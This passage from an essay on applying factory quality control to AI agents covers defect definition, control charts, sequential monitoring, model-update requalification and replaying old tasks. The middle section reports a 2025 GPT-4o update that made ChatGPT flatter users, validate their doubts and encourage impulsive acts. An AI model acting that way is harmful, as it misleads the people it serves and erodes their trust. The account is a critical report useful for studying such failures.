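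### Setting the standard during the work

Defenders of factory methods can reply that the user doesn't need to say everything at the start. The standard only has to exist before someone judges the finished work, and there are several easy ways to get it by then.

The owner can write scenarios, as StrongDM does for its satisfaction score. A scenario for a contract summary might describe what the reader should be able to do with it, such as decide by noon whether to renew, and leave the agent to work out what that requires. The owner can also keep examples. Ten accepted summaries, and two rejected ones with the reasons, show preferences about length and emphasis that few people could put into a rule.

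A half-page outline can expose a misunderstanding that neither side had noticed, because the owner sees that it contains nothing about other suppliers. To ask a good question, by contrast, the agent must already suspect that something is unclear, and Huang and colleagues found that it usually doesn't ask. Thomke and Reinertsen observe that customers struggle to specify something that doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to show them part of it.

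The factory side's best point may be that many of these ambiguities need settling only once. The 30 percent in the sales example is a difference between users, and any one bookkeeper probably means the same thing every month. One $5 question then covers every later report, if the answer is saved in the standing instructions. This makes the request more like a factory product, though the cost of specifying it is spread over twelve reports a year instead of a million parts. A project can also write down its style standards once for all future changes, which would settle some of the maintainers' complaints. A saved answer won't always hold, because people change their minds and use the same words for different purposes. A colleague may also word the request differently, which can cause trouble because agents are sensitive to rewording, as measured in the Princeton study.

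A company can also define some defects without knowing what the user meant. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 45 of the 201 tasks are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as a violation, even if the agent happens to pick the right email, so an inspector can identify the defect from the agent's records. This rule suits actions that are hard to undo, but an agent that applied it to every contract summary would ask a great many questions.

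Scenarios still leave out intent that the user could not have stated and would not have thought to include. An owner who didn't think of payments when asking for the sales report may not think of them when writing its test either.

### How many defects must be definable

Let d be the share of defects, as users judge them, that a standard written before the work was finished would have caught. If the company then prevents every one of those defects, a fraction 1 − d of the original defects remains. To reach a rate the owner can tolerate,

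d must be at least 1 − (tolerable rate / present rate)

If 10 percent of outputs disappoint their users and the owner can tolerate 2 percent, at least 80 percent of defects must be definable in advance. Halving the defect rate would require at least 50 percent to be definable, and reaching Six Sigma's 3.4 defects per million would require 99.997 percent. These are minimums because no company catches every defect it can define.

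METR's results give a rough estimate of how much one kind of standard, automated tests, catches. The tests rejected about 44 percent of the models' attempts, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly another 24 percent, after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers. The tests therefore caught nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable work. A written style guide would have raised that share. No similar figure exists for contract summaries, but it would probably be lower.

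A low d also makes improvement look larger than it is. Suppose half of the defects are definable, and the company cuts those from 5 percent of outputs to 0.5 percent. Its chart shows a 90 percent improvement, but users see total defects fall only from 10 percent to 5.5 percent, and each further improvement on the chart makes less difference to them.

The small company could measure d for its own work. For a random sample of tasks, the requester writes down the standard before the work starts, in as much detail as they normally would. When the work is done, a colleague judges it using only that text, and the requester separately judges whether it is fit for use. The estimate of d is the share of the requester's rejections that the colleague also rejected. The colleague's other rejections matter too, because they show where work failed the written standard but was still fit for use.

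Collecting 25 rejected outputs would take about 250 tasks at a 10 percent defect rate and give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40 percent from 80 percent. The owner should also repeat the calculation in dollars, because one unstated rule about payments can matter more than twenty about wording. The sample should include some outputs that the same person accepted a month earlier. If requesters reject a third of those, as METR's maintainers did, part of the apparent gap between text and intent comes from their inconsistency.

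For each defect the written standard missed, the company can then add a rule, an example or a question to the standing instructions, and measure d again on new tasks. For reconciliations, d should soon pass 80 percent, because the bookkeeper can already write down most of the standard. For summaries that feed a decision, d may stay low however many rules the owner adds, because each decision depends on something different. The owner would do better to spend the checking time on outlines of these summaries, before the agent writes the rest.

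## Does a quality record survive a model update?

Suppose the small company grades 50 of its agent's outputs a day for three weeks and finds that 5 percent are defective. This becomes the baseline, the past performance against which the owner compares new results. By Shewhart's formula, the upper limit for a week of 350 graded outputs is

0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 350) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 percent. Then the provider replaces the model behind the agent, and in the following week 7 percent of outputs are defective.

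That is within the limit, but the limit no longer means much. It describes how far chance alone would move the results if the old causes were still at work, and the owner already knows that one of them has changed. One normal week doesn't show that the new process is as good, either. If the new version's true defect rate were 8 percent, the weekly result would still stay within the limit about six times out of ten. (Insurers have a similar problem, because loss data from old models soon go out of date.)

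### What factories do after a change

A company that supplies parts to a car maker normally has to give notice before it changes a material, machine, subcontractor or production site, and it can't ship the changed part until the customer approves it. Aerospace suppliers carry out a first-article inspection, in which they check one of the first parts from the changed process against every dimension and note on the drawing, including those that inspectors skip in routine production. Full requalification adds a trial run, often of several hundred parts, at normal speed with the usual operators.

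This is affordable partly because parts from one machine set-up are nearly alike, so engineers can learn a lot about the next thousand by carefully measuring one. They can also work out what a change can't affect. A new drill may put holes in the wrong place, but it won't alter the paint, so the supplier only has to recheck the holes.

An agent's outputs vary more than manufactured parts do, so a first-article inspection reveals less. If an update spoils one output in five and the owner thoroughly checks the first 20, the chance of seeing at least one spoiled output is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 percent. But checking 20 outputs is almost useless for detecting a rise in the share of spoiled outputs from 5 to 8 percent.

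It is also hard to know which tasks an update won't affect. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding agent to keep its messages short in April 2026, and the agent became worse at programming. Few people would have thought to recheck the agent's programming after a change to message length.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for supervising agents in institutions, is as strict as a factory about model updates. When a provider releases a new model version, the framework requires the institution to suspend the agent, discard its baseline, build a new one, and return the agent to work only after it passes validation. *Recursive Governance* also explains that ordinary change control would miss the update because the provider, not the institution, made the change.

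### Who can change the process

The small company controls its standing instructions, the agent's tools and permissions, and its automatic checks. Sometimes it can also pin the model, which means requesting the same exact version every time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model's identifier and logging it with every decision. Without that log, the owner can't tell which parts of the quality record came before a model update and which came after.

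The provider controls the model, its retirement date, and the hardware and software that run it. In a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, the provider also writes its own instructions and decides how long the model thinks by default. The tutorial warns that cloud models may change without notice despite their version numbers. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which covers the model's safety, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models, so scores for already launched models may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

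A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids most of this, since the model changes only when the company updates it. Everyone else can postpone a change by pinning a version, but providers eventually retire old versions. A car maker can require a supplier by contract to give notice of changes, while a small company has to accept whatever notice an AI provider gives all its customers.

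### Changes that passed the providers' own tests

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. Much less of the code it wrote ran as delivered, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around it. Those models are long out of date, but providers have since published accounts of similar problems.

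On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to reverse the update three days later. The company now thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. It has promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

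Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 in the systems that run Claude. One fault initially sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Pinning would not have helped, because customers were requesting the same model throughout.

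About 30 percent of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages tended to go to the same one. The fault therefore affected some customers much more than others, and a company could have had a week of very poor results while the provider's average looked almost normal. This is a good reason for a company to keep its own quality record.

In spring 2026, three more changes made Claude Code worse:

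- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. A message in the product explained the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. The bug had passed reviews by people and machines as well as several kinds of automated test.
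- On 16 April, it added the instruction about short messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a drop of 3 percent on one test.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic found that none of the three changes affected its API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. A company that had built its own agent on the API would have avoided them all.

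Even a test of the new version can be out of date by launch day. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of the November models complained of unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed.

The released models were not better at everything, either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a coding-agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A company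 that mostly needs contract summaries could therefore be worse off after the update.

### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Most updates improve an agent overall, and a company that skipped them all would soon have a poor one. But a better average can hide what researchers call negative flips, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such flips in small open-weight models. In one set of programming problems, each of five updates produced between 10 and 17 flips. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the analyzed problems, so every update broke at least 8 percent of what had worked. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so the rate may be quite different for a leading agent.

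Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips. A problem's difficulty for the old version did not fully explain them, and no single measure, such as the new version's confidence, worked best across all tasks and updates. So an owner can't yet identify a few risky tasks and recheck only those, the way the supplier rechecks only the drilled holes.

The same update can also improve results under one set of instructions and worsen them under another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, and kept the instructions fixed while they changed the model. With one set of instructions, agreement with human grades fell from 56 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 36 percent for its successor, GPT-5 Mini. With a more structured set, it rose from 39 to 45 percent. The owner's record therefore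 describes a model together with its instructions, and doesn't carry over when either one is replaced.

That study also matters to companies that use a model to grade their agent's work. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, overall agreement with human graders rose, but the new version misgraded 5.7 percent of the items that the old one had graded correctly. If the grader and the agent change in the same month, the company can't tell which one changed the defect rate. The simplest precaution is to keep a few hundred outputs that people have graded and test every new grader on them.

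Some breakages are much easier to find. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which newer Claude models returned empty data, wrapped their output in an unexpected structure, or wrote in the wrong programming language. An ordinary program can catch all of these in seconds. In the same test, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The authors took this as a hint of a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well.

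### How many outputs it takes to notice

Suppose the update raises the defect rate from 5 to 8 percent. The owner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power, and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The standard approximation is

outputs from each version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,050

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. The owner already has about that many graded outputs from the old version. Grading as many from the new one would take three weeks at 50 a day, and would cost $21,000 at $20 for each careful check. A much longer record would help a little: if the owner knew the old rate almost exactly, about 480 outputs from the new version would be enough.

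Smaller changes are far harder to detect. Suppose every request Anthropic misrouted had produced a defective output. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the defect rate would have risen from 5 to about 5.8 percent. To detect that rise, a company would have needed roughly 14,000 graded outputs from before the fault began and as many from the month or so before Anthropic fixed it.

New models may arrive before a three-week comparison is over. Artificial Analysis counted four releases from Google in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, or about one every twelve days. According to Keverenge, OpenAI released five models between September and the middle of November. No company has to adopt them all, and some were cheaper alternatives rather than replacements. But a company that always moved to the newest model would never finish the comparison.

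### Replaying old tasks

The owner can do better by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose 4 percent of tasks newly fail under the new version and 1 percent are newly fixed, so the defect rate again rises from 5 to 8 percent. The two versions differ on 5 percent of tasks, and the number needed is

(1.96 × √0.05 + 0.84 × √(0.05 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 430

Pairing helps because both versions face the same tasks. In the first comparison, the new version might look worse just because its three weeks of tasks were harder. In a replay, only the tasks on which the versions' results differ affect the comparison. Among 430 tasks, the owner would expect about 17 new failures and four new fixes. If the update had made no difference overall, those 21 tasks would split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 17 to 4 would occur less than once in a hundred replays.

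The saving depends on the two versions failing at mostly the same tasks. If 6 percent of tasks newly failed and 3 percent were newly fixed, the net change would be the same, but the owner would need about 780 tasks. If the versions failed independently, pairing would save nothing. Some of the disagreement between versions is ordinary variation between runs. Replaying a sample of tasks twice on the old version shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

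Replaying past tasks is an imperfect way to compare the two versions. The owner has probably adjusted the instructions until the old version handled these tasks well, which biases the comparison against the new one. Past tasks also leave out the harder work that people hand over once they have a better model. If the old version stopped to ask the bookkeeper a question, the recorded answer may not fit what the new version asks. Replaying a payment safely also requires a copy of the payment system.

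Replays also work only if somebody knows that something has changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. These tests cover announced updates, but they would not have started when Anthropic's requests began going to the wrong servers in August 2025.

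### Watching for unannounced changes

A control chart can catch unannounced changes, but its owner has to decide whether the limits should stay fixed or move. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, fixed limits gave false alarms while the agents were learning new answers. A manager who acted on those alarms would have tried to stop the learning. When the researchers stopped agents from replacing what they remembered, accuracy on the questions with changing answers fell to about 20 percent, no better than chance.

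Moving limits have the opposite weakness. In another of these simulations, the agents' accuracy declined gradually and the limits drifted with the results, so the chart gave little warning. Suppose the company's defect rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week, from 5 percent to 10 percent after 20 weeks. A chart with its limit fixed at 8.5 percent has a better than 80 percent chance of signalling in the twentieth week, if it hasn't done so already. A chart that recalculates its limits from the previous eight weeks has a baseline of 8.9 percent by then and a limit of 13.4 percent, so its chance of signalling that week is below 2 percent.

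The owner could reset the baseline only after a deliberate change and a successful replay. Improvements would still occasionally trigger alarms on the chart, but they are easy to recognise when the chart plots a defect rate.

A weekly chart is also slow, because it judges each week separately and forgets the ones before. Xie's *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends methods that accumulate evidence and raise an alarm the first time a running statistic passes a threshold. One such method dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. To watch for a rise from 5 to 8 percent, the owner could keep a running score:

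- add 15 for each defective output
- subtract 1 for each sound output, but never go below zero
- investigate when the score reaches 125

At a 5 percent defect rate, 100 outputs add 75 points and remove 95, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 8 percent, they add 120 and remove 92, so the score climbs. If errors are independent, detecting the rise takes about 370 outputs on average, or a little over a week at 50 a day, and false alarms occur about once every 6,700 outputs.

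Errors that come in clusters would cause more false alarms, since one strange supplier template could add ten defects in an afternoon. Xie stresses that successive outputs depend on one another through shared context, feedback and tools, so a threshold that assumes independence may be wrong. Xie suggests that operators respond to an alarm by recalibrating, switching to a fallback, calling in human reviewers or suspending a feature. Operators may also have to suspend and rebuild guarantees based on the old behaviour, which amounts to requalification.

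An alarm can also come from a change in the mix of tasks. To distinguish this from a change in the agent, the owner can replay the same few dozen tasks every night on a copy of the company's systems. If those results get worse too, something about the agent has changed. If they hold steady, the work has probably changed. Factories do the same when they check a gauge against a reference part of known size.

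### What outlasts the model

Defenders of factory methods can accept that a defect rate no longer applies after a model update and still argue that most of what the company has learned does. A test that a contract summary must quote the renewal clause is based on what contracts require, so it applies whichever model writes the summary. The same is true of StrongDM's scenarios and the repair to the tool that dropped everything after page thirty.

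Old failures also help in judging new models. After finding the Claude Code bug, Anthropic had two of its models review the change that caused it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic needed a known defect to make this comparison, and the result was a reason to adopt the newer model.

The reply is weaker for instructions that tell an agent how to work. Anthropic added its limits on message length because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and the limits made both models' work worse. It now tests the effect of removing individual lines, and gives instructions meant for one model only to that model. The small company's standing instructions probably include both kinds. "Quote the renewal clause" states what the owner wants, but "Read the contract twice before you start" tells the agent how to work, and may correct for a weakness that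 the next version doesn't have.

The company can check this at its next update by giving the new version several hundred old tasks twice, once with the full standing instructions and once with only the lines that state what the owner wants. If the full instructions produce fewer defects, the lessons about how to work still help. If the short version does as well or better, the company can delete the other lines. The owner should also note which defects people find in the new version's work and what share of them the old tests caught. If that share fell, it would mean that the new version fails in ways the tests weren't written for.

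Even the old defect rate may be worth something, and the company can measure how much. Suppose it has kept records through six updates, and the rate typically moved by about two percentage points, up or down. However long the old record is, it can then predict the new rate only to within about two points. A sample from the new version would be equally precise with

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 119 outputs

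so 10,000 graded outputs from the old version are worth at most about 119 from the new one. If updates typically moved the rate by only half a point, the old record could be worth up to 1,900. If they moved it by five points, it would be worth 19. Six updates give only a rough estimate, but at the current pace of releases a company could collect them within a year. It should calculate the figure separately for each kind of work, because reconciliations may hardly notice an update that upsets the contract summaries.
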